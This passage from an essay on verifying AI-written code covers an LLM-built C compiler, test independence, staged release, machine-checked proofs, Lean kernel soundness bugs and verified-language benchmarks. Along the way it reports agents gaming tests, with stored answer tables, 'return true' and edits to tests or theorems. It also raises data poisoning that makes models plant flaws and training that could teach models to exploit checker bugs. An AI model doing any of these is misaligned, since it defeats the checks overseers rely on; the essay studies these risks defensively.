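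That example doesn't hold up. The documentation in Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* lists the system headers as a requirement. *Fix #1* (figitaki, 2026) quotes an error message from line 34 of a real system header, so the compiler must have been reading it. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), the compiler expanded a short test program and its headers into 3,361 lines.

The agents had instead hard-coded a list of folders in which to look for some of GCC's own header files. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, so on newer systems with version 15, the compiler couldn't build even a program that prints a greeting. Tests on an older system would miss this fault, but it is very different from storing the answers to tests. In his account, Carlini doesn't mention hard-coded values, but he does admit to another shortcut, in which Claude "simply cheats" by calling GCC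 for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors.

The broader criticism has better support. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a compiler writer, found that the compiler accepted many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record. Tests that contain only valid programs can't reveal this. The paper also found code for a standard optimisation that had no effect in the few cases tried. The optimisation affects only speed, so a test that checks only a program's output would pass with or without it.

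The best evidence comes from John Regehr, whose research group made the program generator Csmith. Regehr (2026) started from another user's fuzzing results for a compiler that passed 99% of most test suites. The compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from a second generator, YARPGen. Many of the bugs involved confusing numbers that can be negative with numbers that can't.

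Regehr had Codex fix each bug that he found with YARPGen. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 more YARPGen programs, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate on such programs below about 0.0015%. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, and it mistranslated none of those either. The Csmith result matters more, because Codex hadn't used Csmith's failures to make the fixes. A compiler that worked only on its own tests would not have become this general after 11 small repairs. Regehr still expects it to contain kinds of bugs that neither generator can expose, and Anthropic advises people not to use it, because nobody has validated it for correctness.

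### Keeping tests independent of the code

The easiest remedy is to have a model write the tests from the task description before any model writes the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised detection from 14% to 25%, and even tests written from a deliberately vague description did better than tests written from the code. The tests should also be stored where the agent can't edit them. Otherwise the agent can change the tests to make them pass, and maintainers of public projects often merge agents' changes to tests without review.

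Giving the agent more tests has less predictable effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work but nothing indicated that it was needed.

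Hidden tests give a more accurate score, at least at first. If a team passes each failure back to the agent, the agent gradually learns what the tests contain, and they are no longer hidden. A team that wants to keep measuring reliability therefore needs new hidden tests. Random generators are useful for this because they can produce new inputs indefinitely.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and runs the tests after each one. If they all still pass, they would have missed that fault. At the shop, tests with orders of 30 and 80 euros run the line of code for shipping, so it counts as covered, but both tests still pass when `>=` becomes `>`. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros fails, which reveals the fault.

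*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage and mutation scores correlate strongly with the bugs that tests catch when models wrote the tests from correct code. Tests written from buggy code may expect the buggy behaviour. Suppose the shop's code wrongly uses `>` instead of `>=`, and the agent's test expects a postage charge on an order of exactly 50 euros. When the mutation tool changes `>` to `>=`, the test fails and the mutation score goes up, even though the change corrected the code. Mutation testing can show that tests are sensitive to changes, but somebody still has to know what the code should do.

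### Checking a change after release

Tests can't cover everything customers will do, so many companies also check changes after merging them. Feature flags let a team release new code gradually and turn it off if it is faulty. An online shop can try a new checkout on its own staff, then on 1% of customers, then on 10%, and finally on everyone. Monitoring software compares how often the old and new versions fail. If the new version does worse, the shop turns off the flag or rolls back to the previous version.

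Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders a day, and 2% of payments normally fail. On 1% of orders, the old checkout would produce about 20 failures a day, give or take four or five. If the new checkout fails 5% of the time, it will produce about 50, which monitoring will easily detect. About 30 extra payments will have failed, compared with 3,000 if everyone had received the new checkout for a day.

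Small faults are harder to see. If the new checkout fails 2.1% of the time, it adds one failure a day during the trial, which nobody will notice. After full release it adds 100 a day, still only about twice the normal daily variation.

In the decision rule from earlier, staged release reduces *L*, the cost of a defect that gets through. At the shop, reading a change costs $100 and catches 30% of serious defects. If staged release and quick rollback bring the loss from a serious defect below about $333, reading costs more than it saves, even if every change contains such a defect. For much of an ordinary website, this may be a better argument against reading code than any improvement in the models.

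Staged release, like quick repair, works only for failures the company can detect and undo. An order wrongly charged postage looks like a successful sale, so the shop learns of the fault when a customer complains. Similarly, Claude Code kept running when a fault made it forgetful in March 2026, and Anthropic took 15 days to fix the fault.

Some harm remains after a rollback. Turning off OpenSSL's heartbeat feature stopped further leaks, but it couldn't make stolen keys secret again. OpenSSL's developers also had no way to roll back the copies on other people's servers. A bank may never recover money sent to the wrong account. If a fault has overwritten customers' records, restoring the old code doesn't repair them. A medical pump that delivers ten times the right dose could injure patients even if only 1% of users have received the faulty version. Gradual release reduces how many people such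 faults affect, but it does little when a single failure, such as the leak of a master key, does all the damage.

### Projects that ship unread code

A few developers already rely on automated checks instead of reading the code. In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks typed commands into their parts. He rarely reviews its code and once left Codex working on it unattended for two and a half days. Netclaw, his AI assistant, has thousands of active installations and uses ShellSyntaxTree to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed.

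Stannard gives three conditions for leaving code unread:

- The task is narrow. ShellSyntaxTree doesn't judge whether a command is safe, and when a command is too complex to analyse, it says so and stops.
- Checking is cheap. Thousands of commands with known correct results run in under a minute after each change.
- Feedback is fast. Stannard tries new versions in Netclaw and adds any command that goes wrong to the tests.

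He thinks that most software doesn't meet these conditions and that people should still read most AI-written code. Applications that hold users' data and connect to other systems take much more effort to check.

Stannard's evidence is months of real use, but he gives no failure rate and acknowledges that new versions sometimes break things that used to work. He accepts that his tests can't cover every command someone might type. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these tests, because the agents have already changed the code until those commands passed. He could get a bound on the error rate by drawing new commands from Netclaw's logs before each release and counting the errors before any agent saw the commands. If 3,000 new commands all passed, the error rate on commands of that kind would probably be below 0.1%.

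StrongDM, a software company, banned human code review. According to McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), the company's three-person AI team started in July 2025 with a rule against writing code by hand. The agents soon found they could pass narrow tests with `return true`. The team responded by writing "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to do, and often kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. A language model judges what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

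The agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real ones. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team and being struck that the product managed users' permissions, since security software is the last thing he would expect people to build from unreviewed code. He also questioned the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

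StrongDM's methods deal with several of the problems above, but McCarthy doesn't report how many defects, outages or reverts there were. The demonstrations Willison saw show that the software can work, but not how often it fails. Intercom's revert rate has weaknesses, but it is better evidence than either StrongDM or Stannard offers.

The imitation services are the weakest part of the evidence. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitations. If an agent misunderstands how Okta removes a user's access, it may build the same mistake into both the product and the imitation, and every scenario will pass. The team reduces this risk by requiring the imitations to work with widely used public software written for the real services. It could measure the remaining risk by running a sample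 of scenarios against the real services and publishing how often the results differ.

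## Machine-checked proof of code

Tests try only some of a program's possible inputs. A formal proof, checked by a computer, applies to every input the specification covers. Specialists have written such proofs for decades, but few companies would pay what they cost. Language models can now write many of these proofs, and some computer scientists expect proof to make human review of AI-written code unnecessary.

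### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people or models write proofs and a computer checks them. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Lean is also a programming language, so a program and a claim about it can go in the same file. Here is the online shop's free-shipping rule in Lean, for orders in whole euros and with postage of 5 euros on smaller orders:

```
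def shipping (total : Nat) : Nat :=
  if 50 ≤ total then 0 else 5

theorem free_from_50 (total : Nat) (h : 50 ≤ total) :
    shipping total = 0 := by
  simp [shipping, h]
```

The first two lines are the program, and `Nat` means a whole number from zero upwards. The theorem is the specification. It covers every whole number `total` that is at least 50, an assumption labelled `h`, and claims that shipping then costs nothing. The last line is the proof. It calls `simp`, one of Lean's search tools, which finds these steps:

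1. Replace `shipping total` with its definition, `if 50 ≤ total then 0 else 5`.
2. The condition is true by assumption, so the whole expression equals 0.
3. The claim is now that 0 equals 0, which is true.

Lean passes the detailed steps to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel rechecks everything the search tool finds, so the search tool can be complicated and unreliable.

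If the programmer had written `50 < total` in the program, the theorem would be false, since an order of exactly 50 euros would cost 5 euros to ship. No valid proof would exist, so a correct kernel would reject any attempted proof.

### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

The kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents a nonsensical step, the kernel rejects it and the agent tries again. Tests don't offer this protection, because an agent can write a wrong test that matches its wrong code.

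The agent could still get a faulty program past the check by changing the theorem. If it replaced `50 ≤ total` with `50 < total` in both the program and the theorem, the kernel would accept the proof, and customers with orders of exactly 50 euros would pay postage. So a person has to choose the theorem and keep it where the agent can't edit it. Even the right theorem may leave something out. The original theorem here would also hold for a shop that never charged postage.

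### What proofs used to cost

The standard example of how much work proofs used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

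Under the decision rule, few programs were worth that much effort. At the shop, one change in ten has a serious defect that costs $5,000, so a proof that removed every serious defect would save an average of $500 per change. If an expert costs $100 an hour, half a day per line comes to $400, so the shop could afford to prove only one line per change. At the bank, where a missed defect costs $1 million, proving about 250 lines would be worthwhile at the same defect rate.

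By the middle of 2026, AI had considerably reduced the effort of proving code correct. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help prove the correctness of a safety check in Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. According to a June presentation on Lean's website, the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which would make it four or five times faster. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, one of which took two days.

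### The argument for leaving proved code unread

Kleppmann made his prediction in December 2025, when a specialist still had to guide the model. He expected that need to disappear within a few years. Bugs cost most companies less than proofs would, partly because users bear much of the cost, so most companies don't prove their code correct. Cheap proofs would change that calculation, and AI-written code gives companies a new reason to want them. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Programmers could then ignore the code, as they already ignore a compiler's output.

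This comparison with compilers is better than the one Ball and others make, because a formal specification is exact, unlike an English request. Someone who reads `free_from_50` knows what happens to an order of exactly 50 euros without looking at the function. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty then moves to the specification, which still takes expertise to read and write.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, took the argument further in February 2026 in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, where he is particularly concerned about sabotage. Someone who corrupts a model's training data could make it plant subtle flaws, and could study a project's tests to design flaws that pass them. But no planted flaw can violate a property that the proof covers. A second reader is supposed to provide this protection against insiders, but a proof does so more reliably for the properties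 it covers.

De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time depends slightly on the secret key. An attacker could work out the key by timing the library, even though every output is correct and every ordinary test passes. A proof that the running time doesn't depend on the key would rule this out, but somebody has to think of timing first, because a proof about only the library's output wouldn't cover it.

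He also proposes a shortcut for writing specifications. A person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) tested this approach, using an existing program as the reference. Agents produced faster versions with proofs that they were equivalent to the original. Some of these versions avoided building intermediate data or reordered the computation. Nobody has to write a new specification, but the faster program will have any mistakes that were in the old one.

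### Proving a compression library

De Moura's main evidence is lean-zip, a Lean version of the C library zlib, which a vast number of programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude produce it with very little guidance and no special training in proof. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format. It ran the original library's tests on this version, then stated and proved the important properties as theorems. The fourth step, writing a faster version and proving that it matches the readable one, was still unfinished in February.

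In mathematical notation, the main theorem is

for all *d* and *ℓ*, if |*d*| < 2³⁰, then decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = ok(*d*)

*d* is any sequence of bytes, |*d*| is its length, and *ℓ* is the compression level, a setting that trades speed against size. The "ok" means that decompression succeeds without an error. In words, if you compress any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) at any level and then decompress it, you get exactly the original data back.

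The shop's property test for saved baskets used the same kind of rule, but the theorem covers every possible file below the limit. The number of different 1,000-byte files has over 2,400 digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The size limit exists because Claude's proof relied on an upper bound on the number of steps. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. In the version from Lean's June presentation, the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data up to that size. Programs often need such a maximum anyway, because an attacker can make a tiny file that expands until it fills the computer's memory.

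The theorem doesn't prove that lean-zip produces the real zlib format. As with the shop's property test, functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so lean-zip relies on tests taken from the C library to check compatibility with other programs. The theorem also applies only to decompressing data that lean-zip itself compressed. It doesn't cover how the program handles a damaged file or one that an attacker has written by hand.

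### AI-written proofs in late 2026

zlib is small and has a clear published standard. The largest project since then covers many more libraries but proves less about each. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem describe using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests free software with random inputs. Each library there comes with one or more harnesses, short programs that pass the random inputs to it. Claude turned 239 of these into proofs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

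Each proof shows that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 MB, without misusing memory or failing any check in the harness. Nobody had to write a separate specification. The main limitation, according to *Pre-QED* (2026), is that a proof covers only the calls its harness makes to the library, and other programs may call the library differently. The paper also suggests that harnesses written for fuzzing may not be a good basis for proofs.

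OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. At the pace of Fagan's inspection meetings, a team would need 4,000 hours to get through a 600,000-line proof, but nobody has to read it because Rocq checks the steps.

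Other software depends on these ordinary libraries, but proving that they don't crash is a modest goal. A proof of this kind would have exposed Heartbleed if the harness had sent heartbeat messages, since reading past the end of a message is a misuse of memory. It would miss the shop's postage mistake because that mistake doesn't cause a crash. Some harnesses check more, for instance that decompressing a file restores the original. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard, which is a stronger result than lean-zip's main theorem.

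Trying to prove the libraries correct was useful even where the proof failed at first. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. A proof attempt gets stuck at the case where the code is wrong, however rare it is.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes agents' work on CPython, a program with no precise specification. CPython runs almost all Python code, and in practice it defines what Python means. The agents copied its C functions into Lean line by line, tested each copy against the original and proved theorems about it. By 9 November they had written 613,318 lines of Lean and completed 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. They also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the program or corrupt its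 memory.

These theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests and an AI review connect the copies to the C code that people run. Andrews and Zhang tested each copy on tens of thousands of inputs. By the 3/n rule, a copy that matched the original on 30,000 random inputs would probably differ from it on fewer than 0.01% of similar inputs. That is good evidence, but proof was supposed to improve on testing. A second agent also had to accept each function, and its check has the weaknesses of any AI review.

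Fewer people have tried to prove an ordinary business application correct. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes a standard demonstration website, a blogging service with a database and web pages, written entirely in Lean. The app passes the official tests, but the developer concludes that such an app can only "partly" be correct by construction. Most of the work was normal programming, and the developer proved only a few properties. Much of what matters on a website, such as whether a page makes sense to a customer, is hard to state as a theorem.

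Agents are also worse at proving a whole program than its parts. *Vero* (2026) tested them on 43 Lean projects, each with several modules, where they had to write both code and proofs. The best agent met over 80% of the individual specifications but failed to find the rules that had to hold across a project, or to keep the project consistent enough to build. A company that wants a proof for every change needs agents that can do both, because a change to one function can break proofs about others. The projects also left out most software that runs several processes at once, where people find bugs especially hard to spot.

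### Where the remaining bugs are

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's test of lean-zip's guarantee. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code came with proofs, then asked it to find bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in all, and tried 48 files written by hand to resemble past attacks on zlib.

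Claude found two bugs. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. It used the size stated in a file's header without checking it against the file's actual size, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash. Heartbleed came from the same kind of omission. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every running Lean program, and it could make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Claude found no bugs in the proved compression code.

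The runtime belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that a proof takes for granted. The trusted base differs from project to project:

| Proof | What it establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Compressed data under the size limit decompresses to the original | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, and the hardware |
| Anthropic and Theorem's libraries | No crash or misuse of memory in the calls the harness makes, for inputs under 64 MB | A mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq with the computer it runs on |
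| CPython in Lean | Properties of the Lean copies of 4,071 functions | That each copy behaves like the C original, and Lean's kernel |

Anthropic and Theorem wrote proofs about the compiled instructions instead of the source code, so a bug in the C compiler can't invalidate them. Their proofs are for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 design in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86. The two companies used frontier models with guidance from experts, and the same approach should work for programs from any compiler or language.

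Earlier studies of proved software found the same pattern as the attack on lean-zip. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith. After about six years of processor time, they had found bugs in the unproved parts of CompCert but none in its proved optimisations. In other compilers, they found many bugs in the optimisations. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, published by Fonseca and colleagues in 2017, reported 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and have proofs of correctness. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the proved protocols. Most were where proved code met unproved code, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

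De Moura also claims that proved components will fit together without the integration bugs that software has today. That follows only if the components share a specification and both sides of each connection are proved. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, as in lean-zip, one side was often an operating system, a file or a network that behaved in ways the proof didn't cover.

A machine-checked proof helps a company decide which code people should still read. Human reviewers can miss faults anywhere in a change, so nobody knows where to look for the ones that remain. With a proof, the company knows in advance where faults can be, so it can concentrate its tests and reviewers' time on the unproved code, especially code that handles files and messages from strangers.

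### When the proof checker is wrong

A bug in the kernel is more serious than a bug in a parser because it could make the checker unsound, meaning that it could accept a proof of something false. Lean's official kernel had not been formally verified by December 2025. Kleppmann was therefore too optimistic about Lean that month when he described getting an invalid proof past the checker as "virtually impossible" because the checker is small and itself verified. In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding bugs to test the kernel seriously.

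Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July report a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't affect people who followed Lean's advice to check untrusted proofs in a separate process. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because a check was missing, and this bug affected even people who had followed the advice. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a small example.

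By 1 August, Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had used an AI model to find several other mistakes in the kernel. He then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to get Lean to accept a false proof, two through the kernel and one through the runtime. Lean's September release notes list the fixes. That month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, outside the kernel, that made Lean display an obviously meaningless proof as correct. The security company came across it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

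These bugs probably give little reason to doubt most existing proofs. Lean's developers explain that the flaws they fixed in September require a deliberately constructed input, and that ordinary source code doesn't trigger them. But leaving AI-written code unread depends on accepting proofs from a model that nobody trusts. Training that rewards a model for every proof the kernel accepts could teach it to look for such flaws, much as visible tests led Codex to write a table of stored answers instead of a compiler. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean's checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

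### A second checker, and a proof of the checker

Lean can export a proof so that other programs can check it. The usual choice is nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. In principle, a false proof then has to get past two different sets of bugs. The flaws that came to light in 2026 show how well this works:

| Flaw in Lean | Would nanoda have stopped the false proof? |
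|---|---|
| The Collatz bug, July | No, a week-old version also accepted it because of an unrelated bug |
| Selsam's first group of kernel bugs, by 1 August | Yes, all of them |
| First kernel bug fixed in September | Yes |
| Second kernel bug fixed in September | No |
| Runtime bug fixed in September | Yes, since nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, was unimpressed by the Collatz episode. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he compared exporting proofs to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases, though they came from a deliberate search, not from proofs anyone had believed.

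Paulson's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle and similar systems build complicated features, such as recursive data structures, out of a few basic rules, so a mistake in those features can't make the kernel accept something false. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel, and both have had soundness bugs there. An independent checker for Lean has to implement the same features, which makes it more likely to have bugs in the same places. One such checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because that part of its design came from the official kernel.

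As with AI reviewers, the value of a second checker depends on how often it fails on the same cases as the first. Checkers have a further difficulty because an attacker chooses the proof. Two checkers that rarely fail together on ordinary proofs may still both fail on one built to exploit a different bug in each, as the Collatz proof was. Fooling both is much harder than fooling one, and updating nanoda would have been enough to stop the Collatz proof.

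Lean's developers have since tried to prove that a checker is sound. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional checkers. Claude had written one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and had proved that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. The proof rules out mistakes in con-leche's own code of the kind that caused the Collatz bug. In November, people used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

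Relying on con-leche's proof still means trusting the official Lean kernel, which checked it, and Lean's compiler and runtime, which con-leche runs on and which have not been proved correct. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and prove that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would now have to exploit both Lean's runtime and Rust's, and the two are unlikely to have the same bug.

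These extra checks take little time for most projects. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. De Moura warns that the present method won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. The new checkers also work only for Lean, so they can't check Anthropic and Theorem's 180 million lines, which are in Rocq.

For a company that wants to stop reading its code, unproved code and badly chosen theorems are probably bigger risks than flaws in the kernel. Lean now has 36 independent checkers, by Breitner's count, but all of them would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI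 had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

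## Programming languages with verification built in

In a verified language, an automatic solver does most of the proving that a person or a model would have to do in a proof assistant. The programmer or an agent writes conditions beside the code, a tool turns both into logical formulas, and the solver tries to prove them. If it succeeds, the code meets its conditions for every input.

Dafny is a separate language, and its tools translate programs into languages such as Python and Rust. Verus adds conditions and proofs to Rust, which programmers use for fast, low-level software. SPARK is a restricted version of Ada, a language for software that must not fail. In F*, programmers write the conditions into the types of their functions. Firefox includes encryption code that came from F*.

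### A bug that a textbook proof missed

A precondition is something that must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition must be true when it finishes. This Verus function has one of each:

```
fn midpoint(lo: u32, hi: u32) -> (mid: u32)
    requires lo <= hi,
    ensures lo <= mid <= hi,
{
    (lo + hi) / 2
}
```

Programs use midpoints in binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. A `u32` is a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

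The function works for short lists, but in a very long one the sum of `lo` and `hi` may not fit. If `lo` is 3 billion and `hi` is 4 billion, the sum is 7 billion. Depending on its settings, an ordinary Rust program then either stops or keeps only the part of the sum that fits. In the second case the computed midpoint is 1,352,516,352, which is below `lo`.

Verus uses Z3, a solver that Microsoft developed, to check whether any values satisfy both 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 4,294,967,295 and lo + hi > 4,294,967,295. Such values exist, so Verus rejects the function and reports a possible overflow. According to Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow*, the tool requires a proof that the result fits for every calculation on ordinary variables in code that will run.

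Replacing the calculation with `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` solves the problem:

1. The precondition guarantees that `hi - lo` isn't negative.
2. Half of `hi - lo` is no more than `hi - lo`.
3. Adding `lo` therefore gives at most `hi`, which fits.
4. The result is also at least `lo`, so the postcondition holds.

Z3 now finds no values that break a condition, and Verus accepts the function.

Human readers took much longer to notice this bug. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported it in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his well-known 1986 textbook, *Programming Pearls*. Bentley's reasoning holds for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. *A survey of binary search* describes a long dispute over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the computer's integers.

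Dafny's standard integers have no upper limit, so Dafny would accept `(lo + hi) / 2`. That would be correct if the finished program also used unlimited integers. If somebody copied the function into Java with ordinary 32-bit integers, the sum could overflow and the proof would no longer apply, because a proof depends on the language's model of the machine being accurate. Verus catches the overflow because the code that runs uses fixed-size integers, while arithmetic in the conditions it checks has no limit, as Verus' *Arithmetic in spec code* explains.

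The search also needs a loop invariant, a condition that must hold every time the program goes round the loop. In Verus' *Example*, a tutorial on binary search, the main invariant is that the value lies within the remaining range. The solver proves that this is true at the start and that each pass keeps it true. When only one position remains, the value must be there. Another line states that the range shrinks with every pass, so the search must eventually stop.

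### How far ordinary Rust gets

Rust's compiler already proves that any safe Rust code it accepts is free of many memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. Safe Rust is the part of the language without special permission to handle memory directly. Rust catches other errors while the program runs, for example by stopping a program that tries to read past the end of a list.

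None of this shows that the program does its job. The table compares Rust with the verified languages on two faults from earlier sections.

| Check | Heartbleed's missing length check | `>` instead of `>=` in the free-shipping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Rust | The program would normally stop instead of leaking memory | Passes |
| Verus or SPARK, proving only that no run-time error can happen | The tool rejects the code | Passes |
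| Verus or SPARK, with a postcondition for the task | The tool rejects the code | The tool rejects the code if the postcondition makes an order of exactly 50 euros free |

The proof in the middle row is the easiest to require because the tool itself identifies which operations could fail. For the proof in the bottom row, someone has to write postconditions that state what the function should do. A company could therefore require the middle level everywhere and postconditions only for code where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

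### Models on small tasks

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how well models write such code. "Vericoding" means producing verified code from a formal specification. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications from textbook exercises, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They then tested nine models on a large part of the collection. Each model had to write both the code and the proof, usually within five tries, and received the tool's error messages between tries.

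| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The second-to-last column is more relevant to a company that uses one model than the last column, which people usually quote. The figures also don't prove that Dafny is inherently that much easier. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the lower score for Verus partly to its fixed-size integers and partly to models having seen less of it because it is newer. They think models did worst in Lean because the Lean code they were trained on was mostly mathematics.

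The researchers read a sample of the successful solutions and found that nearly a quarter had valid proofs of something other than the intended task. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly.

Models have since improved a lot, and the older benchmarks can no longer measure that improvement well. In DafnyBench, a model receives a working Dafny program without the hints the solver needs and has to restore them. The best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 study. But *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that these programs average only about 53 lines and that 70 of the 782 didn't compile as published. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) puts the average at 19 lines for two other Dafny benchmarks.

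A high acceptance rate may also be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for writing Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the model's programs for a set of simple problems, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained a postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program finishes, but nothing general about whether its outputs were right. The example that the method gave the model had no postcondition, so the model was following its instructions.

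Success rates fall sharply when a model is given a problem in ordinary language and must also write the specification. On VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, researchers reported that their own system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for the best previously published result. A success rate for AI-written verified code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the specification.

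### Models on real systems

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software. The average task file was 954 lines long, about half of them specification. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks, averaging 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. It did about as well on tasks from an operating system that wasn't yet public, whose proofs it couldn't have memorised.

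These tasks were still easier than starting from nothing, because the models received finished code, a finished specification and the statements of helpful lemmas (smaller theorems that the main proof relies on). Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out the lemmas on the 460 tasks where the original developers had used them. Opus's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%, but the average cost rose to $52. On the hardest project, software that manages other programs across many computers, it proved 41% of the tasks at $96 each.

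The newest results come from *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents inside whole projects. It turned each of 60 target theorems and functions from six Verus systems into a series of levels. The first level keeps nearly all the original supporting proofs, and each later level removes some, until the agent has to prove the target with no help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol completed the final level for 52 of the 60 targets, but the researchers estimate that it could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels.

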